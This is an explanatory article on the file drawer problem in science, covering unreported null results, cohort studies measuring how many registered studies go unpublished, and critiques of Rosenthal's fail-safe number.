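# The File Drawer Problem: Unreported Failed Experiments and the Work They Cause Others to Repeat

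## What is the file drawer problem?

The file drawer problem is the loss of results from studies that researchers carry out but never make public. Studies that found no effect or did not work are most at risk. The name was coined in psychology in 1979 and refers to the drawer where an unpublished study's papers end up. The problem extends far beyond psychology. *Ending publication bias* (Curry, Mercado-Lara and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement developed from a workshop of researchers, editors and funders, describes it as long-standing, deep-seated and worse in some disciplines than in others.

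Suppose a team of psychologists suspects that ten minutes of breathing exercises before an exam raises marks. They recruit 60 students, give the exercise to 30 of them, and find that those 30 score two points higher on average than the rest, a gap that luck could easily produce. Nobody on the team thinks this is worth a paper, so they put the data in a folder and move on. A year later, a second team at another university has the same idea, searches the literature, finds no sign that anyone has tried it, and starts recruiting students.

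Is the second team wasting its time? That depends on what the first team's result meant, which takes a little statistics to work out.

### What it means to find nothing

Researchers usually start from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the treatment makes no difference. They then use the data to compute a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the test were true. A result is statistically significant if its p-value is at or below a cut-off that the researchers fix in advance, by convention 0.05. When there is no real effect, a test with this cut-off will still produce a significant result, called a false positive or Type I error, about one time in twenty. The convention goes back to Ronald Fisher, who at first proposed a level like 0.05 as a sign that a result deserved further attention,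 according to Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*.

A null result is one that does not show the effect tested for, usually because it is not statistically significant. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, the breathing study has a p-value of about 0.44, so its result is null. "Negative result" is a broader term for any finding that a hypothesis is unsupported or that a method does not work. For example, an engineer whose new alloy cracks under load has a negative result, even without computing a p-value. "Failed experiment" is broader still and includes work that broke down for technical reasons or that the researchers abandoned.

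A null result does not prove that there is no effect. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists the belief that it does among 25 common misreadings of statistical tests. A non-significant result means only that the null hypothesis is one of many hypotheses that fit the data. The breathing study's data fit any effect from a loss of about three points to a gain of about seven (the 95% confidence interval).

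A null result is more informative when the study has high statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose the exercise truly adds three points. With 60 students, the power to detect that gain is about 20%, so the team would miss it about four times out of five. Raising the power to 80%, a common target, would take about 350 students. Power can be even lower in real studies. *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* estimates average power at about 10% for samples of 30 in research that compares the brain recordings of psychiatric and healthy groups.

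Researchers often get these basic points wrong. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 surveys covering more than 15,000 students, researchers, clinicians and statisticians, and found misunderstandings in every group. A researcher who takes "not significant" to mean "no effect" will shelve an inconclusive study as though it had settled the question.

### Three kinds of failure

Failures differ in what they can teach. In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, an essay on what language models could do with records of failure, Lee (2026) proposes dividing failures into three types. The scheme is useful, though Lee calls it preliminary and nobody has tested it.

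The most informative type is a sound test that finds no effect, such as a large clinical trial in which the drug does nothing. This type also includes a careful replication (a repeat of a known study to check its result) that does not reproduce the original finding. Later researchers learn from such a result that the effect is probably absent, or too small to matter under those conditions. Hubbard and Armstrong (1992), in *Are Null Results Becoming an Endangered Species in Marketing?*, argue for this reason that a null result from a study with high power can deserve publication. Such a result may mark a dead end, a line of research that cannot succeed, whether or not anyone knows it yet.

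Other tests fail because of their method, and then the result is weak evidence about the idea. In *The importance of publishing null results*, the physicist Caitlin Duffy (2021) describes how she and a colleague used a 33-tesla magnet and a powerful laser to study a superconductor. The laser light ionised the helium gas around the sample, which hid the sample and created a false signal. They eventually found settings that avoided this, but could not reach the temperatures they needed at those settings. They learned nothing they wanted to know about the superconductor, but they learned how the apparatus could produce misleading results and told its other users, who could then plan their own sessions better. Lee would publish a failure of method only where the mistake is common enough for a warning to save others from it.

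In other cases, nobody can say whether the idea or the execution was at fault. Laboratory biology seems to produce many of these. Science Editor (2018) describes the experiment that should take a week but that researchers give up months later because they cannot get the biology to work. Others who hear of such an attempt have no good reason to drop the idea, but they learn which version of the experiment to avoid, or at least to check first. Such cases probably make up a good part of the file drawer. As Curry and colleagues point out, investigators often lose confidence in a line of work, sometimes for good reason, before they have checked a disappointing finding as rigorously as they would check a positive one.

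Lee seems too harsh in counting a sample that is too small as a failure of method, which would put the breathing study in the same class as the ionised helium. A small study with a null result is weak evidence, but it gains value when combined with others. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies that each have a p-value of 0.10. None is significant alone, but together they yield a p-value of 0.01. Other researchers can't combine the results if the studies are never reported.

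### Where results drop out

A result can go unreported at several stages after the data are collected. Some data are never analysed, because the money runs out or the student who collected them leaves. More often, perhaps, the team analyses the data, sees nothing of interest and never writes up the result. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) followed 221 survey experiments from a single American research programme and found that null results mostly went unpublished because researchers never wrote them up. Among the studies that researchers did write up, the strength of the results was not significantly related to whether they were published.

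Researchers may also finish a manuscript and never submit it. Hubbard and Armstrong cite a 1975 survey of the intentions of 36 authors from a leading social psychology journal. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald used the answers to estimate that the probability of submitting a study was 0.59 after a significant result and 0.06 after a null one. Stated intentions are only a rough guide to behaviour, but a tenfold gap is probably too large to be explained by that alone.

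Evidence is mixed on how strongly journals favor positive results among the papers they receive. Olson and colleagues (2002), in *Publication bias in editorial decision making*, tracked 745 reports of controlled trials submitted to the medical journal *JAMA*. The journal published 20.4% of those with positive results and 15.0% of those with negative ones, a fairly small difference. A 1982 experiment described by Hubbard and Armstrong found a much larger difference. In it, 101 consulting editors of two psychology journals judged versions of a manuscript that differed only in statistical significance, and they were more than three times as likely to reject a version without it. Both findings can be right, because the fields differ and researchers may submit only the negative studies they think are strong enough to survive review, which would make editors look more even-handed than they are.

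Publication bias means that a study's chance of being published depends on what it found. In *What if publication bias isn't that?* (2026), a post on the blog Dynamic Ecology, the ecologist Jeremy Fox notes that many discussions blame peer review, or authors' anticipation of it, and asks whether that is always the cause. The experiments that Franco and colleagues followed give some reason to ask, since so many of the null results never reached a reviewer.

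The hardest loss to notice happens inside papers that do appear. A team measures several outcomes, reports the ones that worked and leaves out the rest. The study then counts as published, although part of it is missing. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, in *Underreporting in Psychology Experiments*, call this kind of selection a major contributor to false positives. How far it misleads depends on the tests left out. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) takes the example of a researcher who concludes that jelly beans cause acne on the strength of one significant test, and keeps quiet about 19 null ones. If the 19 tests had high power, they were evidence against the conclusion, and the omission biases it. Had they been too weak to detect anything, readers would have lost much less. (With 20 independent tests and no real effect anywhere, the chance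 of at least one significant result is 64%.)

### Sterling and Rosenthal

The statistical concern predates the term "file drawer problem". Sterling (1959), in *Publication Decisions and their Possible Effects on Inferences*, examined four leading psychology journals from 1955 and found that only 2.7% of the papers that used significance tests failed to reject the null hypothesis.

That figure is too low to be a complete record of the research. Even if every hypothesis that psychologists tested in those years had been true, studies with 80% power would have produced null results one time in five. For only 2.7% of results to be null without selective publication, the studies would have needed an average power of at least 97%, and almost all of their hypotheses would have had to be true. Hubbard and Armstrong list a somewhat higher figure of 8.7% for the same four journals in 1962, and found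 7.8% in three marketing journals between 1974 and 1989. They also allow that researchers may have become better at designing studies that avoid null results, so a low published percentage does not measure how many studies are missing.

Sterling warned that if other investigators do not know about a null result, they may repeat the study independently until one of them gets a significant result by chance and publishes it. When *k* teams test an effect that does not exist, each at the 5% threshold, the probability that at least one gets a significant result is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is slightly more than half for 14 teams. The original researchers may also repeat the study themselves. In Greenwald's survey, researchers put the probability of repeating their own study, exactly or in modified form, at 0.62 after a null result and 0.36 after a significant one.

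Twenty years later Rosenthal (1979), in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, named the problem and described its extreme case, in which journals contain only the 5% of studies that are false positives, while the other 95%, which are non-significant, sit in file drawers in the laboratory. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas and all of them are wrong. About 50 tests will come out significant anyway. If journals print only those 50, every paper in them is mistaken, although nobody has cheated or miscalculated.

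Rosenthal meant this as an extreme case, not a description of psychology, and went on to calculate how many unpublished null studies it would take to overturn a published finding. Under less extreme assumptions, many published findings are still false. If 100 of the 1,000 ideas are right and the studies have 80% power, the journals print 80 true findings and 45 false ones. At 20% power, the level of the breathing study, they print 20 true findings and the same 45 false ones. The other 80 real effects stay in the file drawer, among the ideas that people gave up on.

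### Neglect, concealment and the harm they do

Researchers may leave a result unreported because writing it up doesn't seem worth the trouble. Several who explained themselves to Franco and colleagues had simply given the write-up a lower priority and turned to other projects. Researchers may also hide a result because silence gives them an advantage. A laboratory that has found that an approach fails may be content to let a rival spend a year on it. Some cases fall in between. Science Editor mentions the fear that contradicting a colleague's result will make an enemy of someone who reviews one's grants and papers. A researcher who stays silent for that reason avoids the colleague's hostility but gains nothing over a competitor. An easier way to report would tempt researchers who had not bothered, but it would do little to move those with a reason to hide the result.

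Either way, the silence can do two kinds of harm, one of which is to distort the evidence. In the breathing study, a gap between the groups had to exceed about five points to be significant. If the true gain is three points, any study of that size that reaches significance must overstate it, and so will a literature made up of such studies. The same thing happens in the brain-recording research, where nearly all the significant differences in samples of 30 were more than five times as large as in the full dataset. Evidence can also be distorted more directly. Franco and colleagues found that two authors whose experiments had not worked out later published support for their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit.

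The other harm is wasteful duplication, which is work that a team would have dropped or changed if it had known of an earlier failure. Alexander Lvovsky, a quantum physicist interviewed in *No result, no problem?* (Ball, 2016), says that many groups in his field work on similar or even identical problems, so publishing negative results would clear away dead ends quickly. Not every repeat is wasteful, however. It would be wasteful for the second psychology team to run another 60 students because it didn't know about the first team's study, but if it had known and recruited 350 in response, it would have been doing what the evidence called for.

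The two harms can occur separately. If successes and failures went unpublished at the same rate, the published average would stay about right, but teams would still repeat each other's work. A missing null result can also skew a review of the evidence even if nobody would have repeated the study. Duffy's result with ionised helium didn't distort anyone's view of superconductors, but if she hadn't reported it, other groups could have wasted time on the machine. Franco and colleagues, who study survey experiments, where readers care about the size of an effect, consider distortion more troubling. Lvovsky, whose colleagues often attempt the same thing at the same time, is more concerned about the lost work.

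## How many studies go unreported, and are they mostly the null ones?

A literature search finds only reported studies, so estimating the size of the file drawer requires another method. The easiest is to ask researchers, though their answers are only opinions. In one survey, Dutch animal researchers guessed that about 50% of animal studies in non-profit organisations are published, and 10% of those in companies, according to van der Naald, Wenker and colleagues (2020), in *Publication rate in preclinical research*. Investigators can also check which conference abstracts became papers, but a researcher with a disappointing result may never have presented it at a conference.

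The best evidence comes from inception cohorts, which are sets of studies listed before anyone knew their results, for example by a grant programme, a registry or an ethics committee. The results therefore can't influence which studies investigators count when they follow the cohort to see which ones become public. If the psychologists with the breathing exercises had needed an ethics committee's approval, their study would be on its list even though the data ended up in a folder.

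Such lists exist only where researchers have to declare a study in advance. Biomedicine has many, because researchers must specify their planned experiments to get approval to experiment on people or live animals, as *Measurement challenges and causes of incomplete results reporting of biomedical animal studies* explains. Social science has fewer. A list shows only that a study is missing, not what it found. Somebody has to ask the people who ran it, and not every cohort study has done so.

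### Survey experiments in the United States

The experiments that Franco and colleagues followed came from Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation. Researchers propose an experiment, for example one that compares answers to two wordings of a question, and TESS runs the successful proposals on representative samples of American adults. Reviewers vet every proposal, and they accepted fewer than a quarter in the years after 2010. TESS also requires adequate statistical power, so an unpublished TESS study is unlikely to be simply a bad one.

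The archive held 249 experiments from 2002 to 2012, most of them in political science and psychology. Franco and colleagues searched for papers from each one and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 for which they found none. They excluded seven that had appeared as book chapters and 21 whose results or publication status they could not determine, which left 221.

Franco and colleagues graded each study by its authors' own account of the results. A study was strong if the tests supported all or most of its hypotheses, null if all or most went unsupported, and mixed otherwise. They chose not to reanalyse the data, partly because the proposals were confidential and outsiders could not always tell which analysis the authors had intended. They also reasoned that authors decide whether to write a paper based on what they think they found. People may remember an abandoned study as more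 of a failure than it was, but the pattern held even when Franco and colleagues assumed unrealistically high rates of misclassification.

| Fate of the study | Null | Mixed | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never written up | 31 | 10 | 4 |
| Written up, not published | 7 | 32 | 31 |
| Published | 10 | 40 | 56 |
| Total | 48 | 82 | 91 |

About 21% of the null studies were published, against 62% of the strong ones. Nearly all of this gap arose before a journal was involved. Authors never wrote up 65% of the null studies, compared with 4% of the strong ones. Among the studies they did write up, 59% of the null ones and 64% of the strong ones were published. However, only 17 null studies were written up, so a moderate preference among editors for strong results could have gone undetected.

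Studies with null results were clearly more likely to go unpublished, but most unpublished studies were not null, because only 22% of all the experiments had null results. Of the 115 unpublished studies, 38 had null results, 42 had mixed results and 35 had strong results. Null results were the majority only among the studies that nobody wrote up (31 of 45).

Franco and colleagues received detailed explanations from 26 researchers whose null studies never became papers. Fifteen believed that a null result had no chance of publication, even though some of them found their own result interesting.

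Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023), in *Knowledge Production Processes*, repeated the exercise by surveying people who had applied to TESS between October 2012 and January 2018. Among the 107 respondents' projects that TESS had funded, 46% of those with a null result were published, against 75% of those with a significant one. Researchers never wrote up 28% of the null results and 8% of the significant ones. They wrote up but never submitted another 15% of the null results and none of the significant ones. Among papers that were submitted to a journal, the share eventually published was almost the same, at 81% for null results and 82% for significant ones.

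In *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2025, published version) conclude that researchers have become substantially more likely to write up null results. Some of that improvement may come from a change in how studies were classified. The later survey asked only whether the main hypothesis was significant and had no mixed category, so 43% of the funded studies counted as null, about twice the earlier share. Suppose we count enough of the earlier mixed studies as null to match that 43%, count the rest as strong, and assume that both groups fared like mixed studies in general. The earlier share of null studies that were never written up then falls from 65% to about 39%, and the earlier gap in publication rates between strong and null studies falls from 41 points to about 23. On those figures, researchers did get somewhat better at writing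 up null results, but the publication gap did not narrow, since it was 30 points in the later period.

### Registered studies on the Open Science Framework

TESS covers a single, well-funded kind of experiment. *An Inception-Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Publicly Shared* (Ensinck and Lakens, 2025) drew on a much more varied population, the studies that researchers had preregistered on the Open Science Framework (OSF). To preregister a study, researchers make a dated record of its hypotheses and methods before seeing the data. They can keep the record private on the OSF for up to four years, after which the site makes it public automatically. The records therefore reveal studies that the researchers would never have mentioned again.

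Ensinck and Lakens examined 169 research studies from registrations made up to November 2017, allowing at least four years for each to be shared. Researchers had publicly shared 104 of them, or 61.5%. For the whole registry, Ensinck and Lakens estimate 5,316 of 9,172, or 58%. The two figures probably differ because the sample had almost equal numbers of registrations opened by researchers and registrations opened automatically by the site, and the full registry does not. Sampling error alone gives the 61.5% a range of about 54% to 69%.

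Van den Akker notes in a signed review of the preprint, *PREreview of An Inception Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies are Published*, that Ensinck and Lakens counted preprints as publications, which raises the share of studies counted as published. They left out studies run jointly by many laboratories, as well as Registered Reports, which journals accept based on their question and methods before the results exist. Both kinds are probably published more often than most studies, so leaving them out lowers the share. Van den Akker adds that the registry consists mostly of psychology studies, so the estimate is of little use for other disciplines.

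When Ensinck and Lakens emailed researchers to ask why a study had stayed unpublished, the most common reasons were logistical, such as running out of time or changing jobs. Null results and rejection by journals came next. These reasons overlap, so the ranking may understate the role of null results. A researcher with a striking result will usually find the time to write it up. Nine of the 26 authors who gave Franco and colleagues their reasons had put other projects first after a null result, and could truthfully have said they were short of time.

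### Randomised trials in economics

*Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed cohort so far and counts hypotheses as well as studies. The cohort consists of 317 randomised trials that economists entered in the American Economic Association's registry between 2015 and 2017. The researchers set out their selection rules in a plan, *Pre-registration, Reporting Guidelines and Publication Patterns in Economics* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2024), which they filed before questioning any authors. They took only each lead researcher's earliest trial, and dropped registrations with too little detail to use and trials they knew had never gone ahead.

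Coders split each registration into separate hypotheses. One was that pupils in schools that received a grant would score no differently in Kiswahili in 2013 from pupils in other schools. Trials with several treatments and outcomes can produce long lists, and the average was about 16 hypotheses per trial. The coders then searched papers, appendices and policy reports for a numerical estimate that matched each hypothesis, accepting small departures from the registered version. The whole process took about 11 hours per trial.

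The trials registered 5,057 hypotheses in total. Eight to nine years later, an average of 42% of each trial's hypotheses had a public result. This average gives every trial equal weight, however many hypotheses it listed. Trials with long lists reported a smaller share of them, so the figure would be lower if every hypothesis counted equally. Counted that way, it is about 30% in the interim results for 230 trials presented in *Pre-registration, Reporting Guidelines, and Publication Patterns in Economics* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2025). Experts whom the team asked for forecasts had predicted that 76% of hypotheses would be missing, but the true average was 58%.

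Only 19% of the trials had no paper. They account for 19 of the 58 missing percentage points, and the other 39 come from trials whose papers left out, on average, almost half of the registered hypotheses. In the interim data, nearly a third of the hypotheses missing from such trials involved a treatment and an outcome that both appeared in the paper, but the authors had not reported that comparison.

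Of the public results, 64% were null, a share that would be surprising if economists routinely suppressed null results. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues found that null results made up 67% of the results in working papers, which authors circulate without waiting for a journal, and 66% in journals outside the five most prestigious. The share in the top five was 51%, though only 31 trials had appeared there.

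In February 2025, the same team, Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues, had concluded from the first 230 trials that null results were less likely to be published. Null results were about eight percentage points less common in published papers than in unpublished ones, but the standard error was six points, so chance could easily have produced the difference. As the sample grew, the gap between working papers and journals outside the top five shrank from six points to about one. The final paper finds little evidence that null results are missing more often than other results.

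### Asking the authors for the missing results

To learn why so much was missing, Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues ran a randomised trial on the studies' authors. For 51 studies, the team did not contact the authors. For another 90, it emailed them about the importance of reporting and included a blank form for their results. For 88 studies, it sent the same email and a form already filled in with every result the coders had found, and asked the authors to correct it and either supply the rest or explain why they could not. For the last 88, it also offered up to 30 hours of a research assistant's time, or $1,500 to hire one locally.

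The general appeal had no significant effect on how many results were available. Across the two groups that received it, the filled-in form raised the share of results available by 6.2 percentage points. The offer of help added nothing to this. Six research teams used the assistants, and nobody took the money. Explanations were easier to obtain than results. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues report in the final paper that, counting both, the filled-in form cut the share of unaccounted-for hypotheses by 16.4 percentage points.

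The results that authors supplied are the most direct evidence on whether missing findings differ from public ones. About 68% of the supplied results were null, compared with 65% of those already available for the contacted studies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But this evidence is limited, because the 221 recovered hypotheses came from only 27 studies and only about a quarter were new to the public record. More than half had been public all along in places the coders had overlooked, and another fifth were results the coders had seen but judged inconsistent with the registration. Authors who had deliberately hidden a null result were presumably also among the least likely to supply it.

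The explanations covered 653 hypotheses in 48 studies. For about half of these hypotheses, no data existed, because the intervention had failed or never happened, or because it had gone ahead but the researchers had not collected the data. For another 20%, the researchers had data but had not yet analyzed it, and for 19% they said the study had too little power to test the hypothesis. These proportions may not hold for researchers who gave no explanation, but they do mean that the 58% overstates how many results economists are withholding.

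### Animal experiments

Animal experiments need official approval, which leaves a record of what researchers planned. Few of these protocols are public, so cohort studies have relied on the files of individual institutions. In *Publication rates in animal research*, Wieschowski, Biernot and colleagues (2019) used archived protocols from two German university medical centres to follow 158 studies that had certainly been completed. They found at least one publication from 67% of them, or 58% excluding doctoral theses. This measure is generous, because one published experiment was enough for a whole protocol to count. They did not find out what the unpublished studies had shown, so their cohort cannot show whether null results go unpublished more often.

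van der Naald and colleagues used a similar method at the University Medical Center Utrecht, where they followed 67 protocols from three departments. Seven years gave researchers ample time to publish. By then 46% of the protocols had led to a full paper, and 60% to a paper or at least a conference abstract. The team also counted the animals. Researchers had used 5,590 of them, and the publications accounted for 26%. For mice, rats and rabbits the figure was 23%, and for pigs, dogs and sheep it was 52%.

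When asked why results had stayed unpublished, the Utrecht researchers most often mentioned a lack of statistical significance, the study being only a pilot, and technical problems with the animal model. Null results were therefore a more prominent reason here than in the replies from OSF users. But the Utrecht team did not compare publication rates for null and significant results. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* notes that some of the missing animals may have had no result to report, because researchers may have used them in pilot studies or to test new techniques.

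### Why the cohorts disagree about null results

The sharpest conflict is between the TESS experiments, where studies with null results were a third as likely to be published as those with strong results, and the economics trials, where null results seem no more likely than others to go unpublished. Much of this conflict arises because the two comparisons cover different stages. The economists compared working papers with journal articles, so researchers had already written up every result in the comparison. Franco and colleagues also found no significant difference at that stage in the TESS experiments. The large loss they found was among studies that nobody wrote up. Any similar loss in economics would be among the 61 trials without a paper, but nobody knows what most of those trials found.

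The unit of analysis probably explains most of the remaining difference. A null result can be published in a paper that also reports significant results, whereas a study with only null results has to be published on the strength of those alone. Imagine a trial of cash grants with 16 registered hypotheses, six of which turn out significant. The researchers publish a paper about the effects on income and school attendance, and report the ten null results in the same tables. Someone who counts hypotheses will record ten published nulls, while someone who asks the researchers how the study went may hear that it worked. If all 16 results had been null, the researchers might never have written the paper, and all 16 would be missing.

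Working papers do not explain the conflict. Franco and colleagues counted a TESS study as published only if it had appeared in a journal or book, which would miss any null results circulated less formally. Counting every written-up study as reported raises the share to 35% for null studies and 96% for strong ones, which widens the gap. Including working papers matters more for the overall level of reporting, since 98 of the 317 economics trials had a working paper and no journal article.

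The timing of the studies can't be the main reason either. The first TESS cohort ended in 2012, before many of the reforms that encouraged researchers to report null results, while the economists registered their trials from 2015 onward. But the second TESS cohort ran until January 2018, and Moniz and colleagues still found that researchers wrote up null results much less often than significant ones.

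Field may matter more, partly because experiments cost more in some fields than in others. Only 10 of the 249 experiments in the first TESS archive came from economics. Many of the registered economics trials were large field projects, and about two-thirds took place in low- and middle-income countries. A team that has spent years on such a project has good reason to publish whatever it finds. Cheap experiments are easier to abandon. When TESS turned down a proposal, many applicants went ahead with inexpensive online samples instead, and they left 41% of their null results unwritten, compared with 28% for the funded projects. With so few funded null studies, that difference could be chance. Wieschowski and colleagues found a similar tendency in German animal research, where 73% of the larger studies and 61% of the smaller ones led to publications. This doesn't prove that cost is the cause,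 since expensive studies also tend to be better designed.

The hardest explanation to test is that researchers who preregister differ from those who don't. Economists who enter a trial in a public registry know that anyone can later compare the plan with the paper, while TESS proposals were confidential when Franco and colleagues did their study. People who register may also care more about reporting null results. Neither the OSF nor the economics cohort includes unregistered studies for comparison. Within the economics registry, Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues found that trials with a detailed analysis plan had public results for 44% of their hypotheses, barely above the overall 42%, and that 67% of those results were null, against 64% overall. A more detailed commitment therefore made little difference, but these figures don't cover researchers who make no public commitment.

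### What the cohorts agree on

In every cohort, a great deal of research remains unreported long after researchers have had time to publish it. The share of studies with no public report ranges from about a fifth in the economics registry to a third in the German animal research and about two-fifths on the OSF. Medicine falls in the same range. *Publication of Results of Registered Trials With Published Study Protocols, 2011-2022* estimates that 36% of clinical trials with a published protocol had no published results. Counting only protocols from 2019 or earlier, which leaves out the most recent trials, lowers the estimate to 25%. Counting studies also understates the loss, because the reported work omits 58% of the economists' hypotheses and 74% of the Utrecht animals.

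The evidence also suggests that most missing studies are lost before submission and that journals reject only a small part of them. In both TESS cohorts, a study's result made little or no difference to whether it was published once researchers had submitted a paper. When explaining why studies went unpublished, OSF users cited logistical reasons more often than rejection.

Null results make up a large part of the file drawer. In the TESS experiments, where the investigators knew what the unpublished studies had found, researchers were much more likely to abandon null results than others. But the unpublished studies also included 35 with strong results, so a scientist who learns that a colleague tried an idea and never published it shouldn't assume that the idea failed.

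## Can hidden studies be detected from the published ones?

Most research leaves no list of planned studies for a cohort study to follow, so the main evidence about its file drawer is the published results. If null results are missing, the published ones should look too successful.

### The excess of positive results

In many fields, positive results came to make up a larger share of published papers. Fanelli (2012), in *Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries*, examined more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007 whose authors said they had "tested" a hypothesis. The share reporting support for the hypothesis grew by over 22%, from about 70% of papers to about 86%, and grew fastest in the social sciences and some biomedical fields. Fanelli suggests that research was becoming less pioneering, less objective, or both. However, De Winter and Dodou (2015), in *A surge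 of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades*, found that negative results were also increasing rapidly in absolute terms.

Political science looks even more one-sided. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used a language model to classify 101,475 articles published since 2010 in 156 journals. Among the 39,820 that used statistics, 94% of abstracts reported at least one significant result and 1.7% reported only null results, a share that hardly changed in fifteen years.

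A high success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it would be if nobody selected the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared standard psychology papers with Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results exist. The paper's first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 standard papers, but in only 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Sampling error with 71 papers is about 12 percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the gap.

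The difference in success rates could also arise because the two groups of researchers tested different kinds of hypotheses. Wilson and Wixted (2018), in *The Prior Odds of Testing a True Effect*, point out that some sets of studies start with fewer true hypotheses than others, and researchers may choose Registered Reports for ideas they doubt. At 80% power, we would expect a 44% success rate if about half the hypotheses were true. But, as with the journals Sterling examined, no choice of hypotheses would explain the standard papers' 96% success rate at that power.

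The rest of the gap could come from published studies whose results were made to look positive. Researchers may try several analyses until one is significant (p-hacking), or claim they set out to test a hypothesis they thought of after seeing the data (HARKing). Either practice turns a null study into a positive paper, so no study goes unpublished. Registered Reports make both practices harder, so Scheel and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from publication bias and how much from inflated false positives. Fabrication also produces positive results, but de Winter and Dodou cite a meta-analysis in which only about 2% of researchers admitted to fabricating or altering data.

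### Rosenthal's fail-safe number

In *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, Rosenthal reasoned that a published finding was safe if overturning it would take an implausibly large number of hidden null studies.

The calculation starts with *k* published studies of the same effect. Each has a Z score, which is its estimated effect divided by the standard error, a measure of how far the estimate is likely to be off by chance. When there is no real effect, Z scores average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. A Z above 1.645 is then significant at the 5% level in a one-tailed test, meaning one that looks for an effect in a single direction. To combine the studies, one adds up their Z scores and divides by √*k*, because the sum of *k* independent scores has a standard deviation of √*k*:

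combined Z = ΣZ / √*k*

Now add *X* hidden studies whose Z scores average zero. They leave the sum unchanged, but the divisor grows to √(*k* + *X*). The combined result falls to the edge of significance when

ΣZ / √(*k* + *X*) = 1.645

Squaring both sides and solving for *X* gives the fail-safe number:

*X* = (ΣZ)² / 2.706 − *k*

Here ΣZ is the sum of the published Z scores, 2.706 is 1.645 squared, and *k* is the number of published studies. *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis* (Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos, 2014) reports that Rosenthal suggested considering a finding robust to unreported studies if *X* was greater than 5*k* + 10.

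Ten published studies with an average Z of 1.2, for example, would have a sum of 12 and a combined Z of 3.8, which chance alone would produce less than once in 10,000 tries. The fail-safe number would be 144 / 2.706 − 10, or about 43. That is below Rosenthal's threshold of 60, so the finding would fail his test.

The mistake is to assume that the hidden studies average zero. If there is no real effect, all the studies together average zero. Take away the significant ones, which have the highest scores, and the average of the rest must be negative. Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, puts it at −0.1085 when the top 5% are missing. Each hidden study then also pulls the sum down slightly, and the equation for the ten studies becomes

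(12 − 0.1085*X*) / √(10 + *X*) = 1.645

The solution is about 23 hidden studies, roughly half of Rosenthal's figure.

The error matters more in large literatures. Scargle imagines 1,000 studies of a nonexistent effect, of which researchers publish only the 50 that are significant by chance. The published studies have an average Z of 2.06 and a combined p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁸. Rosenthal's formula gives a fail-safe number of about 3,900, far above his threshold of 260 for 50 studies, so the finding passes. Yet the file drawer holds only 950 studies, and including them would make the apparent effect vanish. Even six false positives with the same average Z would pass.

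*A Generalized Publication Bias Model* (Schonemann and Scargle, 2008) traces the dispute over the fail-safe number to a 1978 paper in which Rosenthal and Donald Rubin reviewed 345 studies of how people's expectations influence others. Rosenthal and Rubin calculated a fail-safe number of 65,122 and thought it unlikely that so many unpublished studies existed. Elashoff gave a counterexample in a commentary in the same issue. In 1980 Darlington noted that if all 345 studies were false positives, researchers would have needed to run only 6,900 in total, and explained that the hidden studies' average had to be negative. *Psychological Bulletin*, which had published Rosenthal's 1979 paper, rejected Darlington's manuscript and, in 1988, a similar one by Thomas.

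That same year, Iyengar and Greenhouse (1988) published the argument in *Selection Models and the File Drawer Problem*, along with a formula that uses the negative average. Darlington's explanation of the error in the file drawer calculation had by then gone unpublished for eight years.

Even the corrected number has limited use. The negative average applies only when there is no real effect. If the effect is real but small, the hidden studies may average above zero, and more of them would be needed to overturn the finding. The number also concerns only whether the combined result is significant, which is a poor guide to how far the published studies exaggerate the effect. Researchers kept using Rosenthal's version anyway. Fragkos and colleagues cite two reviews of how researchers assess publication bias, in which the fail-safe number appeared 22% of the time in psychology and 30% in ecology.

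### Estimating the chance that a null result appears

Iyengar and Greenhouse preferred selection models, which describe how a study's chance of publication depends on its result. Researchers using this approach estimate how many null results there should be, count how many were published, and infer what selection would explain the difference. Briggs and colleagues do this for political science with a model simple enough to follow by hand.

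They first estimate how often a test should give a null result. An earlier estimate put average power in political science at 25%. They assume that three-quarters of the hypotheses political scientists test are true, which they consider generous. True hypotheses then produce significant results in 0.75 × 0.25 of all tests and false ones in 0.25 × 0.05, for a total of 20%. The other 80% of tests should give null results.

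Next, they suppose that a study has five independent main tests. The chance that all five give null results is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Out of 1,000 such studies, about 328 would find nothing significant, and the other 672 would have at least one significant result.

The last step estimates how many of the wholly null studies were published. The model assumes that all 672 studies with a significant result were published and that their abstracts mention it. In the actual journals, there are about 1.8 abstracts with only null results for every 100 with a significant one. At that rate, about 12 of the 328 wholly null studies were published, or just under 4%. A study with a significant result was therefore about 27 times as likely to be published.

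The exact figure depends on guesses, because nobody knows what share of political scientists' hypotheses are true, and tests within a study are rarely independent. With only one main test per study, the chance falls below half a percent. It rises with more tests and higher power, but Briggs and colleagues found that it stayed under 10% across the range they considered.

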